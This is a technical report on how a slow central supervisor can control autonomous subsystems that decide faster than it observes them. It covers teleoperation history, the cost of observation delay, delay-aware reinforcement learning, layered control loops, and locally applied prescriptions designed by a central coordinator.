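# Central Oversight of Autonomous Subsystems That Decide Faster Than Their Supervisor Can Observe

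## Background: supervisors slower than the agents they supervise

Many automated systems have a supervisor, a central controller (human or machine) that directs several subsystems. Each subsystem is an agent that senses and acts on its own part of the world without waiting for orders. Suppose a robot hand adjusts its grip 100 times a second, and signals between the hand and its supervisor take 250 milliseconds in each direction. If a glass starts to slip, the hand makes 25 more adjustments before the supervisor learns of it. Even if the supervisor decides instantly, its command takes another 250 milliseconds to arrive, so the hand makes at least 50 adjustments, and either saves or drops the glass, before it can receive any response.

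The same count works for any such system. The hand's repeated cycle of sensing, deciding and acting is its local loop, and the time between two successive decisions (here 10 milliseconds) is the decision period. The observation delay runs from an event in a subsystem to the supervisor's knowledge of it. Observation delay, plus the time the supervisor takes to decide, plus the time its command takes to arrive, make up the round trip. Then:

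local decisions per round trip = round trip ÷ decision period

The hand therefore makes 500 ÷ 10 = 50 local decisions before the supervisor's response arrives. The count rises to 60 if the supervisor is a computer that needs 100 milliseconds to decide, and to 150 if it is a person who needs one second. A result below one means the response arrives before the next local decision, which is ordinary direct control.

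Sending commands more often does not lower the count. Even if the supervisor sent a command every 10 milliseconds, one for each local decision, each command would rest on information 50 decisions old by the time the hand carried it out. The count also does not measure harm. Fifty decisions by a heating controller may change almost nothing, because a room warms slowly.

A half-second delay is realistic. The cheapest way to control a repair robot in Earth orbit from the ground is through geosynchronous relay satellites. *Time-delayed operation of a telerobot via geosynchronous relay*, a paper on research at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, puts the resulting loop delay at half a second to two seconds, depending on the number of relays. A subsystem that decides 100 times a second would make 50 to 200 decisions in that time, not counting those it makes while the operator thinks.

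### The formal setting

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods in which an agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each, and adjusts its policy so that total reward rises. A policy is a rule that maps what an agent knows to what it does. Q-learning, the most famous method of this kind, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total reward to expect after taking action a in state s. After each step it moves the estimate a little towards what actually happened:

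Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new state, the maximum runs over the actions a′ available in s′, and α sets the size of the correction.

The usual model of the agent's world is the Markov decision process (MDP), a tuple ⟨S, A, T, R, γ⟩. S is the set of states and A is the set of actions. T(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, R(s, a) is the immediate reward, and the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much future rewards count relative to immediate ones. The agent observes the full state, and the next state depends only on the current state and action.

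In a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the agent does not see the state. A POMDP extends a Markov decision process with a set Ω of observations and a function O that gives the probability of each observation, given the action just taken and the state it led to. Many states may produce the same observation, so a good policy generally has to use the history of actions and observations.

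The decentralised version (Dec-POMDP) replaces the single agent with a team. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Amato, 2026) defines it by a tuple, which in this report's notation is ⟨I, S, {Aᵢ}, T, R, {Ωᵢ}, O, H, γ⟩, where I is the set of agents, Aᵢ and Ωᵢ are the actions and observations of agent i, and H is the number of steps before the process ends. T, R and O now depend on the combined actions of all the agents, and the team receives one shared reward. But each agent must choose its actions using only its own history hᵢ, so its policy has the form πᵢ(hᵢ) = aᵢ.

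That tuple has no element representing a supervisor, and no agent has access to another agent's history while the team runs. A supervisor can only influence the agents by working out their policies πᵢ beforehand or by using an extra channel, which the model must represent explicitly, including its delay.

Working out the policies beforehand also takes a lot of computation. An MDP can be solved exactly in time polynomial in the size of the problem, whereas solving a finite-horizon Dec-POMDP is NEXP-complete, which Amato describes as essentially doubly exponential. For example, an agent with two actions and two possible observations can face 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 31 different observation histories over five steps, so it has 2³¹ deterministic policies, about 2.1 billion. Two such agents have 2⁶² joint policies, about 4.6 × 10¹⁸. Practical methods don't search every policy, and the complexity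 result describes the worst case, but five steps of the robot hand last only 50 milliseconds.

### Three ways to divide control

In a fully central arrangement, the supervisor chooses every action of every subsystem. Every observation must reach the supervisor, and every action must come back, within one decision period. Amato describes this assumption as "fast, free, and perfect communication". With a perfect link, no other arrangement can do better, because each action can depend on what all the subsystems have seen. If a round trip takes 50 decision periods, the supervisor cannot respond within one period. It can still choose every action, but it must use old information, which reduces performance.

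In a fully decentralised arrangement, each subsystem applies its own policy to its own observations, so no messages are needed while it runs. The subsystems may also learn separately, which is the only option when they have no shared training phase. More often, designers use centralised training with decentralised execution, in which they train the agents with information from all of them, then run each on its own observations. Training can use any available information, including the true state and the other agents' policies, and it ends before the delay starts to matter. But if conditions later change in a way that training did not cover, the supervisor has no part in the response until it can install new policies.

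In a hierarchical arrangement, a slow upper level sends commands to faster lower levels, which carry them out and send summaries back up. The textbook section *Hierarchical Control*, in *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, describes a delivery robot built this way. The top layer holds a list of named places and gives the middle layer the coordinates of the next one and a limit of 200 steps. The middle layer steers towards the target, turns left whenever a whisker sensor touches an obstacle, and reports whether the robot has arrived. The two layers need to exchange only one order and one yes-or-no answer for each leg of the journey.

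If a round trip between those layers takes 50 steps, the robot loses some time at each stop waiting for its next target, but it still avoids obstacles on the way. The top layer loses detail. If a named place moves and the lower layer cannot report the new position, the top layer keeps sending the robot to the wrong coordinates, no matter how fast the link is.

### How supervisory control began

The use of hierarchical control to handle delay is older than modern reinforcement learning. Around 1945, engineers began building mechanical arms that copied an operator's hand movements, so that people could stay outside a sealed "hot cell" while handling the radioactive material in it. The space programme raised the prospect of using such arms on the Moon, where a radio signal from Earth takes about two and a half seconds to travel there and back. Some had suspected that such a delay would make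 remote manipulation impossible.

Sheridan and Ferrell (1963), in *Remote Manipulative Control with Transmission Delay*, timed a simple manipulation task under delay at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). They found that under certain circumstances they could predict the completion time from performance measures that did not depend on delay. Ferrell (1965), in *Remote manipulation with transmission delay*, reported that most operators adopted the same strategy without prompting, which he called "move-and-wait". They moved without feedback, stopped, and waited for the delayed result to appear before moving again. An operator who tries to correct continuously reacts to errors that earlier corrections may already have removed, and so tends to overshoot. Sheridan later explained in *Teleoperation, Telepresence, and Telerobotics* that when the remote arm also pushes back on the operator's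 hand after a delay, the push itself makes the system unstable.

Move-and-wait is safe but slow. In *A Rate-Controlled Teleoperator Task With Simulated Transport Delays*, Pennington (1983) had four people use a simulated arm to line up a probe with a series of holes. The total delay ranged from zero to two seconds, split evenly between the outward and return paths. The participants moved and waited at every delay of a quarter of a second or more. With the better of two control schemes, their average completion time in seconds rose linearly with delay, as 137 + 145 × delay. They therefore took about 210 seconds at half a second of delay and 427 at two seconds, about three times as long as without delay. If nearly all the extra time was spent waiting, which is how Ferrell had explained the linear increase, the slope of 145 is roughly the number of waits.

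The delay had no effect on accuracy in Pennington's experiment, but this is limited evidence that slow supervisors can be accurate. Pennington had told the participants that accuracy mattered more than time, and the board with the holes did not move while they waited. Most local loops that decide 100 times a second do so because their surroundings keep changing.

To deal with delay, *Supervisory control of remote manipulation* (Ferrell and Sheridan, 1967) proposed moving the fast control loop to the remote machine, which makes limited decisions of its own while a person at the home base supervises it. The person sends a goal, and the machine senses, compares and corrects on the spot until it reaches the goal or gets stuck. The person then waits once per goal instead of once per movement. Sheridan notes that even with no delay in the link, the machine can also react faster than a distant human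 to an imminent collision or a slipping object.

An MIT experiment from the same year shows that the early gains were modest. McCandlish (1967), in *A Computer Simulation Experiment of Supervisory Control of Remote Manipulation*, simulated a pair of fingers that had to pick up a block and put it in a hole. The operator could steer directly or switch on one of three automatic routines: grasp and lift, search for the hole, or lower and release. Direct steering had no effect while a routine ran, but the operator could switch the routine off at any time. McCandlish counted the commands each operator sent as a measure of how much attention the task took. The supervisory mode had some advantages when the task was hard to control directly, but it took more training, and the routines reduced the operator's perceptual burden more than they shortened the job. Anecdotal evidence also suggested that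 operators wanted to watch the automatic routines anyway, to reassure themselves that the machine was doing what they had intended.

That last observation still holds. A supervisor who delegates no longer needs to steer but still wants to check, and checking uses the same slow link. The supervisor also has the new job of stating goals in terms the machine can carry out. McCandlish expected this to take real effort, and more as the language of commands grew richer.

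### Why supervisors fall behind

Distance was the only difficulty in the Moon case, but a supervisor can also fall behind subsystems in the same room. Transmission delay is the easiest cause to measure because it is just the time observations and commands spend in transit. Designers can shorten it with a better link, but not below the limit set by the speed of light.

Even with a perfect link to its subsystems, a supervisor needs time to compute. The delivery robot example rules out the design in which one perception system feeds a full description of the world to one reasoning engine, because it is too slow and because slow reasoning about distant goals fits badly with fast reactions to obstacles. Adding subsystems increases the computation. Ten subsystems with five possible actions each have 5¹⁰ joint actions, nearly ten million, and a supervisor that compares them one by one must repeat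 the comparison for every decision. Amato gives this exponential growth as the reason that central control scales poorly.

Even with a fast link and easy decisions, a supervisor can have too many subsystems to watch. *Supervisory Control Systems* (Sheridan, Fischhoff and colleagues, 1983) lists the need to absorb large quantities of information rapidly among the demands of supervisory jobs in settings such as nuclear power plants and aircraft. Sheridan writes that one command station can supervise many remote robots, but he also cites tracking experiments suggesting that one person has great difficulty controlling several independent tasks at once. If a person watches 20 subsystems and needs three seconds to look at each, every subsystem gets one look a minute. A subsystem that makes 100 decisions a second then makes 6,000 decisions between looks. This wait is observation delay, just as time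 on a satellite link is, because the supervisor does not know of an event until it looks.

These causes all lengthen the same round trip, but they need different fixes. Adding a second person can help the one with 20 screens, but it does not shorten the satellite delay, which needs a faster link. A designer therefore has to know why the supervisor is slow before deciding what to fix.

Some delay will remain after every repair, so designers have to determine which decisions can stay central, and with what drawbacks. The robot hand's grip adjustments must be local, since any command about them arrives 50 decisions late. The supervisor can still choose which glass to pick up, because waiting for that choice delays the task by only half a second. Cases between these are harder, such as two hands carrying one tray. Each adjustment by one hand changes what the other should do, and the supervisor,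 the only one that sees both hands, responds half a second late.

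## What observation delay costs a central controller

A response that arrives half a second late can be almost as good as an instant one, or almost worthless. The difference lies in what happens to an error while nobody corrects it, and a model with a single number is enough to work this out. Let x(t) be the distance between a subsystem and the point where the supervisor wants it at step t, and let

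x(t+1) = a·x(t) + u(t) + w(t)

Here u(t) is the supervisor's command, and w(t) is a random disturbance with mean zero and variance s², independent from one step to the next. The constant a determines how an uncorrected error changes over time. The error grows by a tenth at each step when a = 1.1, stays the same when a = 1, and shrinks by a tenth when a = 0.9.

At step t the supervisor sees only x(t−d), the state d steps ago, but it remembers the commands it has sent. Applying the equation d times gives

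x(t) = a^d·x(t−d) + (effect of the commands since then) + w(t−1) + a·w(t−2) + … + a^(d−1)·w(t−d)

The supervisor can calculate the first two parts exactly. It knows nothing about the disturbances except that they average zero, so its best estimate x̂(t) is the sum of the first two parts. The best command is then u(t) = −a·x̂(t), which cancels everything the supervisor knows about and leaves

x(t+1) = w(t) + a·w(t−1) + … + a^d·w(t−d)

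All of these disturbances struck after the last state the supervisor has seen, so no command sent so far can have allowed for them. They are independent, so their variances add:

smallest steady variance = s²(1 + a² + a⁴ + … + a^(2d))

With s² = 1, the formula gives these values:

| | No delay | d = 10 | d = 50 | No control at all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a = 1.1 | 1 | 34 | about 79,000 | grows without limit |
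| a = 1 | 1 | 11 | 51 | grows without limit |
| a = 0.99 | 1 | 10 | 32 | 50 |
| a = 0.9 | 1 | 4.7 | 5.3 | 5.3 |

A supervisor with no delay does equally well in every row. At a delay of ten steps, the supervisor of the a = 0.9 system lowers the variance only from 5.3 to 4.7, because most errors have faded by the time its correction arrives. At 50 steps, its corrections have almost no effect on the variance.

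In the unstable system, delayed control is much better than none but still poor. The variance stays finite at any fixed delay, but with a delay of 50 steps the typical error is about 280 times the size of a typical disturbance. No real robot hand could make corrections that large, and it would have dropped the glass long before the error reached that size.

Late control is most useful in the a = 0.99 row, where errors fade slowly, as they do in the heated room. A supervisor ten steps behind still cuts the variance there from 50 to 10.

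The delay d can represent the whole round trip, because constant delays in observing and in acting have equivalent effects and add up (Liotet, 2023, *Delays in Reinforcement Learning*). The 50 steps in the table therefore correspond to the robot hand under a supervisor that decides instantly.

These figures assume a supervisor that has the exact value of a and accounts for its own earlier commands. If it instead treats the old reading as current, it sends u(t) = −a·x(t−d). With a = 1 and a delay of one step, a single bump of size 1 then produces the errors 1, 1, 0, −1, −1, 0, repeating indefinitely. Operators in the early teleoperation experiments avoided this overshooting by stopping to wait. The supervisor in the calculation above avoids it by accounting for commands whose effects it has not yet observed.

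### The delayed decision process

The same remedy works for any Markov decision process. To choose well, the agent needs both the last state it has seen, s, and the actions taken since, a₁, …, a_d, because those actions have changed the situation. Together they contain everything the agent can know about the current state, so the list (s, a₁, …, a_d) can serve as the state of a new process that has no delay. At each step, the oldest action, a₁, acts on s to produce the next visible state, the remaining actions move up one place, and the newest action joins the end.

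*Delayed homomorphic reinforcement learning for environments with delayed feedback* (2026) restates the central result, from Katsikopoulos and Engelbrecht, that this reformulation preserves optimality. Q-learning or any other standard algorithm can therefore run unmodified on the enlarged state.

The drawback is the size of the new process, which has |S||A|^d states for a task with |S| states, |A| actions and a delay of d steps. A task with 100 states and four actions grows to 400 states at a delay of one step, and to about 105 million at ten. Liotet cites applications with delays from one step, in simulated driving, to 63 steps, in the control of fluid flow. At 63 steps, the same 100-state task would have about 10⁴⁰ states.

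The growth is less severe than it looks, for two reasons. First, a neural network receives the enlarged state as a list of numbers, so ten remembered actions add only ten entries, or ten short groups of entries. *Reinforcement Learning for Control Systems with Time Delays* (Alves Neto, 2026) describes this growth in input as linear and recommends the method for short, fixed delays. Second, the transitions are sparse. After a given action in the small task, at most 100 of the 105 million enlarged states can come next, because only the visible state is uncertain. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Impaired Observability* (2023) shows that this sparseness still allows efficient exploration.

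A controller that doesn't take into account its pending actions, those that have not yet taken effect, can perform badly even when the delay is tiny. *Reinforcement Learning with Random Delays* (2020) reports a test on a simple task in which every action took effect one step late. Soft actor-critic, a widely used learning algorithm, performed at a nearly random level when it saw only the delayed observations, but it learned the task once its input included the pending action.

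"Optimal" here means the best any agent could do with the same delayed observations, which is generally worse than what an agent without delay could do. Liotet proves that a longer delay lowers the highest reward an agent can reach. Intuitively, an agent with a short delay can always ignore its newest observations and act like one with a long delay, but not the reverse. In the scalar example, even a perfect learner could not get the variance below 34 when a = 1.1 and d = 10.

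The construction also depends on conditions that a slow supervisor may not meet. The supervisor must know how old each observation is, so messages need reliable time stamps. It must also choose each action before the next observation arrives. Otherwise, its latest action is still undecided when it must be added to the list, and the supervisor falls further behind with each step. Liotet assumes this does not happen, and suggests holding each action for several steps if it does in practice. A supervisor can also send goals instead of actions, as in delay-aware hierarchical learning.

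### Ways to learn under delay

Most remedies try to spare the agent from learning a separate response for every possible list of pending actions. One of them is to predict the present. Given the last seen state and the actions since, the agent works out a probability for each state the system may now be in, which Liotet calls the belief. For a delay of two steps,

b(s₃ | s₁, a₁, a₂) = Σ p(s₂ | s₁, a₁) · p(s₃ | s₂, a₂)

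where the sum runs over every state s₂ the system may have passed through. The agent then acts on the belief, which may be a much simpler object than the list it came from.

Prediction needs a good model of how the system moves, because small errors add up. A model that is right 95% of the time at each step, with independent errors, is right at all ten steps only about 60% of the time. Reducing the belief to a single best guess, such as its average, is also risky. If a robot is equally likely to be just left or just right of a pillar, its average position is inside the pillar. The scalar controller could rely on an average only because its equation is linear and its aim was to keep the variance small.

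Liotet also studies imitation. A designer first trains an expert that sees the current state, usually in a simulator, where removing the delay is easy. The delayed agent then acts in the delayed environment and learns to copy what the expert would have done at each moment. This separates learning the task from coping with the delay, but it assumes that the expert's choice is a sensible target for an agent with less information. A driver who last saw the road two seconds ago should perhaps slow down, and won't learn to do so by copying an expert who speeds up because they can see that the road is clear.

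A third approach is to learn first under a shorter delay, where the enlarged state is smaller, and use the result to guide learning under the longer one. *Boosting Reinforcement Learning with Strongly Delayed Feedback Through Auxiliary Short Delays* (2024) estimates the value of actions under the short delay, then uses a belief to carry these values over to the long delay. In one example with a true delay of ten steps, a helper task with a delay of five improved performance, but one with no delay made it worse. The task without delay is the easiest to learn, but its values are the least useful for acting on old information. The method works best when someone can tune the shorter delay to the task.

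Designers can also make better use of each recorded run. The algorithm in *Reinforcement Learning with Random Delays* replaces the remembered actions in stored experience with ones its current policy would choose, so older data stay useful as the policy changes. It did slightly better than soft actor-critic on the enlarged state when the total delay was one step, and clearly better when it was three.

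These methods all help an agent get closer to the best performance possible under delay, but none can reveal a disturbance that struck after the last observation. To exceed that performance limit, something closer to the subsystem has to respond.

### A fast, crude loop under a slow, accurate one

A local loop may be quick but have only simple sensors and little computing power, while the supervisor is slow but well informed. Nakahira, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Diversity-enabled sweet spots in layered architectures and speed-accuracy trade-offs in sensorimotor control*, study how these two weaknesses combine, using mountain biking as their example. Their model is the scalar equation with a = 1, where x is the rider's distance from the centre of the trail. If no disturbance exceeds size 1, the worst error over time is at least

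max(0, T) + 1/(2^R − 1)

T is the total delay in steps, and R is the signalling rate, the number of bits the control loop can carry per step.

The first term arises because disturbances of size 1 can accumulate for T steps before any correction takes effect. The second arises because R bits can specify only 2^R different commands. If the error was at most e, a new disturbance can raise it to e + 1, and choosing the best available command divides this range by 2^R. The error settles where e = (e + 1)/2^R, which gives e = 1/(2^R − 1). One bit leaves an error of 1, three bits leave one seventh, and seven bits leave less than a hundredth. Further bits soon make little difference, while each extra step of delay adds 1 to the error.

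Nakahira and colleagues also derive an average-case version, max(0, T) + 1/(2^(2R) − 1), for the mean squared error. This bound agrees with the earlier table. They count the delay from the moment a disturbance strikes, so d = 10 corresponds to T = 11. With perfectly accurate signals, the bound is then 11.

The delay T equals the signalling delay plus other internal delays, minus any advance warning, so it is negative when the warning is longer than the delays combined. A rider who sees a bend well before reaching it has time to plan, so a slow response does no harm, but the rider has no warning of a bump noticed only when the wheel hits it.

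To test whether errors from delay and from rounding add up in people, the researchers had four participants use a wheel to steer a cursor along a winding trail. In some runs they changed the timing, from 0.8 seconds of extra warning to 0.4 seconds of extra delay. In others they rounded the wheel's effect to between 1 and 7 bits, and in a third set they did both. Each setting lasted 30 seconds, and they discarded the first ten. After they allowed for the error participants made with neither change, the error with both changes was roughly the sum of the errors with each one.

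A separate comparison tested bumps from the motor in the wheel, turns in the trail, and both together. The error with both correlated at 0.57 with the sum of the separate errors. This supports adding the two errors only loosely, because the correlation accounts for about a third of the variation. Four people are also too few to show how widely the result holds.

If bumps and bends do add up in this way, different loops can handle them. Nakahira and colleagues give a bound for two loops when the slow one has enough warning:

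worst error ≥ ε·(fast loop's delay + 1/(2^R_fast − 1)) + 1/(2^R_slow − 1)

Here ε is the size of the largest bump relative to the largest change in the trail. Suppose ε is 0.1, the fast loop has a delay of one step and one bit per step, and the slow loop has a delay of 20 steps and ten bits per step. With the fast loop handling the bumps and the slow loop following the trail, the bound is 0.1 × (1 + 1) + 0.001, or about 0.2. Using fast loops for both jobs raises the bound to 1.2, because one bit per step is too little to follow the trail precisely. Using slow loops for both raises it to 2.0, because bumps accumulate for 20 steps.

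Human eyes work in much this way. The reflex that keeps the eyes steady when the head moves has a delay of about 10 milliseconds and uses a nerve of 20,000 thick fibres. Following a moving object has a delay of about 100 milliseconds and relies on the optic nerve, which has around a million much thinner fibres. Readers can check the difference by waving a hand in front of the face while holding the head still. The hand blurs at one or two cycles a second. If the head shakes instead, the hand blurs only above about 20 cycles a second.

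Matni, Ames and Doyle (2024), in *Towards a Theory of Control Architecture*, find the same arrangement across engineering. In the Apollo spacecraft's guidance system, a slow layer planned the route and a fast one kept the craft on it. The fast layer has to use simple rules because it has no time for elaborate calculations. Matni and colleagues argue that a mix of layers can outperform any single layer when each suits its part of the task.

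How decisions should be divided between a supervisor and a subsystem depends on warning as well as speed. A slow supervisor can choose the delivery robot's next destination because the need for one is visible well in advance, but the robot itself has to react to a stone under its wheel, which comes without warning.

This simple model leaves out much that matters in practice. It fixes a at 1, but Nakahira and colleagues note that delay in an unstable system can cause oscillation, a qualitatively different problem. It does not limit the strength of a correction, but a strong cyclist can recover from a push that would throw a weaker one. It also treats the two loops as independent. On a real trail, bumps shake the rider's head and blur the view of the next bend, so when the fast loop fails, the slow loop gets worse information. Matni and colleagues likewise leave uncertainty out of their basic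 framework and call treating it systematically an important open problem.

### Teams that see each other late

The equations so far describe one subsystem. When several subsystems depend on each other, each can observe its own state immediately but learn late what the others have done. *Rainbow Delay Compensation* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested teams of learning agents in this position, where information about teammates and opponents arrived after delays that could vary by source and over time.

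The researchers used three small movement games and three battles from the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a standard test in which a team of game units must destroy an enemy force. They trained the battle teams with random delays of zero to six steps, and the movement teams with delays of three to nine. They then ran 1,280 test episodes at each delay setting.

Their method adds a compensator, which uses recent observations, past actions and the known age of each piece of information to reconstruct what the agent would see without delay. The Echo version works forward one step at a time, while Flash reconstructs the observation in a single calculation. Training is centralized, so the part of the system that evaluates actions can see the true global state. The agents also learn from a teacher trained with delays of only one to three steps.

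The table gives the percentage of battles won at fixed delays. The compensated team uses Echo, observation history, central training and the teacher.

| Battle and training | 0 steps | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 units against 5, trained without delay | 99.7 | 64.6 | 26.6 | 1.9 | 0.1 |
| Trained with delay, no compensation | 82.9 | 79.3 | 84.9 | 69.9 | 65.0 |
| Trained with compensation | 99.8 | 99.8 | 99.8 | 97.1 | 80.0 |
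| 5 units against 6, trained without delay | 84.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Trained with delay, no compensation | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Trained with compensation | 86.3 | 85.2 | 79.9 | 65.2 | 51.8 |
| 6 units against 8, trained without delay | 92.0 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Trained with delay, no compensation | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Trained with compensation | 94.1 | 89.3 | 57.6 | 19.5 | 6.2 |

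In the two harder battles, a strong team almost never won once its observations were delayed by two steps. Training the same algorithm under delay did not help, because the team then failed to learn how to win even without delay. Compensation restored nearly all of the lost performance at two steps. At eight steps, a longer delay than any seen in training, the team of six won only 6.2% of its battles.

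The compensator accounts for only part of the method's success. In the battle of six against eight, the researchers also tested a version without it. Agents began training with current observations and gradually lost them, while the evaluating component saw the true state. That team won 70.6% of battles at a delay of two steps, but only 12.7% at four, where the full method won 57.6%. Better training explained much of the performance at short delays, and the rest of the method mattered more as the delay grew. In the easiest battle, gradually withdrawing current observations was enough by itself to win 88.4% at eight steps, more than the full method's 80.0%.

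Delay did less harm in the movement games. In one, three agents spread out to cover three landmarks, and scores are negative, with those closer to zero being better. The compensated team scored −31.8 without delay and −33.2 at twelve steps, while a team trained without delay fell from −33.1 to −67.2. In another game, three pursuers chased a faster opponent, and the compensated team's score still fell from 209.8 to 160.5. This fits the scalar result, since old information about fixed landmarks remains correct while an opponent that reacts to the chase makes old information wrong. The experiment did not test that explanation.

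Fu and colleagues' experiments with teachers are also relevant to the imitation methods described earlier. Their first teacher, which had trained without delay and saw current observations, failed. They suspect that its advice, based on perfect information, misled students who did not have that information. The teacher with short delays worked much better.

Compensating for delay also takes time. In the chase game with a six-step delay, Echo took about 20 milliseconds per calculation and Flash took about four. In a robot hand that decides every 10 milliseconds, Echo would take two decision periods, adding to the delay it was meant to remove. Flash would finish within one period, but its performance usually fell faster than Echo's as delays grew.

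The method also assumes that each agent sends information only about itself, so it does not cover networks in which one agent relays information about another. The compensator needs the true, undelayed observations as training examples. A simulator can easily supply these, but a fleet of robots already at work may be able to collect them only afterwards, if every robot keeps a complete record.

### What remains unsolved

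Alves Neto's 2026 survey groups methods for handling delay into five families: adding history to the state, giving the agent a learned memory, predicting the present, training across many different delays, and enforcing safety constraints. He recommends prediction for long but regular delays. When delays vary unpredictably, an explicit model of the delay becomes unreliable, so he prefers learned memory and training across many delays. He also prefers learned memory for large teams, where lists of past states and actions grow too big.

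These recommendations rest on a qualitative comparison of the literature because researchers have no common benchmark for learning under delay. Most build their own test environments and delay patterns, so a success rate from one study is weak evidence of how a method would rank in another. Fu and colleagues compare many versions on the same tasks, which makes their results unusually informative, but the tasks are games.

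The lack of stability proofs is a deeper gap. Control engineers have long had mathematical tools for showing that a delayed system will settle down, but most learning methods have only been shown to work in their designers' tests. In Alves Neto's comparison, only methods built around safety constraints offer strong guarantees, and delay can weaken even those. A filter that checks an action against an old observation may approve an action that is no longer safe. Delay-resilient shields address this problem.

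The methods also perform worst when delays are long, which is when a supervisor would most need them. Lists of pending actions become unwieldy, predictions accumulate errors, and learned memories become less reliable at connecting an action with a result that appears much later. With many subsystems, each link may have its own delay and may fail occasionally, but most existing methods assume a simple or fixed pattern of communication.

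## Rules designed centrally and applied locally

A supervisor that cannot choose an action in time can still choose a prescription beforehand. A prescription is a rule that gives an action for each thing a subsystem may observe locally. Unlike the command "run", the prescription "run if you have a job" can produce the right action even when the supervisor does not know whether there is a job.

A small example shows how much this can help. At each step, two machines each receive a job with probability 1/2, independently of each other and of earlier steps. A machine sees its own job at once, but the supervisor learns of it one step late. A job lapses unless its machine runs in that step. Running with a job adds 1 to the machines' shared score, and running without one subtracts 1. If both machines run in the same step, the score falls by a further 1.5, perhaps because they overload a shared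 power supply.

Late commands don't help here, because the last step's jobs carry no information about the current ones. A machine ordered to run has a job half the time, so it earns 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 on average. Ordering both machines to run loses 1.5. A supervisor that issues commands can therefore average at most 0, which it could also get by switching both machines off.

Now suppose the supervisor gives both machines the prescription "run if you have a job". Each earns 1 half the time, so their combined average is 1 per step. Both run in a quarter of the steps, which subtracts 0.25 × 1.5 = 0.375 and leaves 0.625. A supervisor with live information would run exactly one machine whenever there was at least one job, and would earn 0.75. The 0.125 difference comes from the steps in which both machines have jobs. Neither can see the other's job, so both run and earn 0.5 together, instead of the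 1 that one machine would earn alone.

### The common-information approach

*Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing* (Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis, 2012) turned this idea into a general method for finding the best local rules. The method splits what each agent knows into two parts. The shared part, c, is what all the agents know, and is usually old. The private part, ℓᵢ, is what only agent i knows, and is usually recent. If the agents share every observation and action after a delay of s steps, c covers everything up to s steps ago, and ℓᵢ holds agent i's own observations and actions since then.

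Next, they imagine a coordinator that sees c but none of the private parts. It chooses a prescription γᵢ for each agent, and the agent applies it to its private information:

aᵢ = γᵢ(ℓᵢ)

The coordinator is a single decision-maker with incomplete information. The hidden state is (x, ℓ₁, …, ℓₙ), the true state of the world together with everything the agents privately know. The coordinator's "action" is the whole set of prescriptions, and its observation is whatever new data the agents add to c. The problem is a POMDP because the current hidden state and prescriptions determine what every agent does and, together with chance, determine the reward, the next hidden state and the next shared data, regardless of what happened earlier.

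The coordinator does not restrict the agents. Suppose each agent has its own rule gᵢ(ℓᵢ, c). Once c is fixed, the rule depends only on ℓᵢ, so it is a prescription that a coordinator could issue, and the agents would take the same actions in every situation. Conversely, the agents can carry out any coordinator strategy themselves, because they all know c and can work out what the coordinator would prescribe. The best coordinator strategy therefore gives the best possible set of local rules.

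Standard POMDP theory then supplies the structural result. The coordinator needs only its belief b, the probability of each hidden state given c, so some optimal set of rules has the form

aᵢ = gᵢ(ℓᵢ, b)

An agent can replace the shared history, which grows at every step, with this belief. To find the rules, the coordinator works backwards from the last step with

V(b) = max over (γ₁, …, γₙ) of E[ r + V′(b′) ]

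where r is the immediate reward and V′(b′) is the value of the belief at the next step. An ordinary POMDP has the same equation, except that there the maximum runs over actions, and here it runs over functions.

Nayyar and colleagues give a small example in which this shortens the search. Each of two agents sees a shared bit and its own private bit, then chooses between two actions. An agent can face four combinations of bits, so it has 2⁴ = 16 possible rules, and the two agents together have 16 × 16 = 256 pairs of rules. The coordinator instead compares 4 × 4 = 16 pairs of prescriptions for each value of the shared bit, or 32 in all.

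*Decentralized stochastic control* (Mahajan and Mannan, 2013) points out that the coordinator is fictitious. Its calculations use only what every agent knows, so each agent can do them itself. A real supervisor can do them instead, but its prescriptions take time to arrive. When the subsystem acts, the information behind a prescription is a full round trip old, just as it would be for a command. The advantage of a prescription over a command is that the subsystem combines it with its own latest observation.

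### Late information still improves the rules

In the first example, the supervisor could have issued its prescription once and stopped watching, but this changes if jobs persist. Suppose a machine with a job has one again at the next step with probability 0.9, whether or not it ran, and a machine without a job stays without one with probability 0.9. If both machines had jobs last step, letting each run if it has a job now earns 0.9 + 0.9 − 1.5 × 0.81 = 0.585, while letting only one do so earns 0.9.

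The table gives the expected earnings for each report the supervisor could receive. Where only one machine is allowed to run, it is the one more likely to have a job.

| Last step | Best direct command | Both run if they have a job | Only one runs if it has a job | Live information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both had jobs | 0.8 | 0.585 | 0.9 | 0.99 |
| One had a job | 0.8 | 0.865 | 0.9 | 0.91 |
| Neither had a job | 0 | 0.185 | 0.1 | 0.19 |
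| Average | 0.6 | 0.625 | 0.7 | 0.75 |

A supervisor that uses only reports that are one step old and picks the better prescription in each row averages 0.721. This is about three quarters of the way from the fixed rule (0.625) to live control (0.75).

This benefit ends abruptly when the delay reaches five steps. If machine 1 already runs whenever it has a job, letting machine 2 do the same adds p₂ − 1.5·p₁·p₂, where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that each has a job. The addition is positive only when p₁ is below 2/3. A machine that had a job d steps ago has one now with probability (1 + 0.8^d)/2, which is 0.9 after one step, 0.70 after four and 0.66 after five. From five steps on, p₁ is below 2/3 whatever the report showed, so no report can change the best prescription and the supervisor can go back to the fixed rule.

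The example also shows why the rules should be designed together. Suppose machine 1 now has a job with probability 0.9 and machine 2 with probability 0.7, and only machine 2 may run. The pair earns 0.7. If machine 1 starts running too, the total falls by 0.045, and if machine 2 stops, it falls to zero. Neither machine can raise the total by changing only its own rule, but swapping their roles would raise it to 0.9. Mahajan and Mannan call such a solution person-by-person optimal and warn that it can be arbitrarily worse than the best one.

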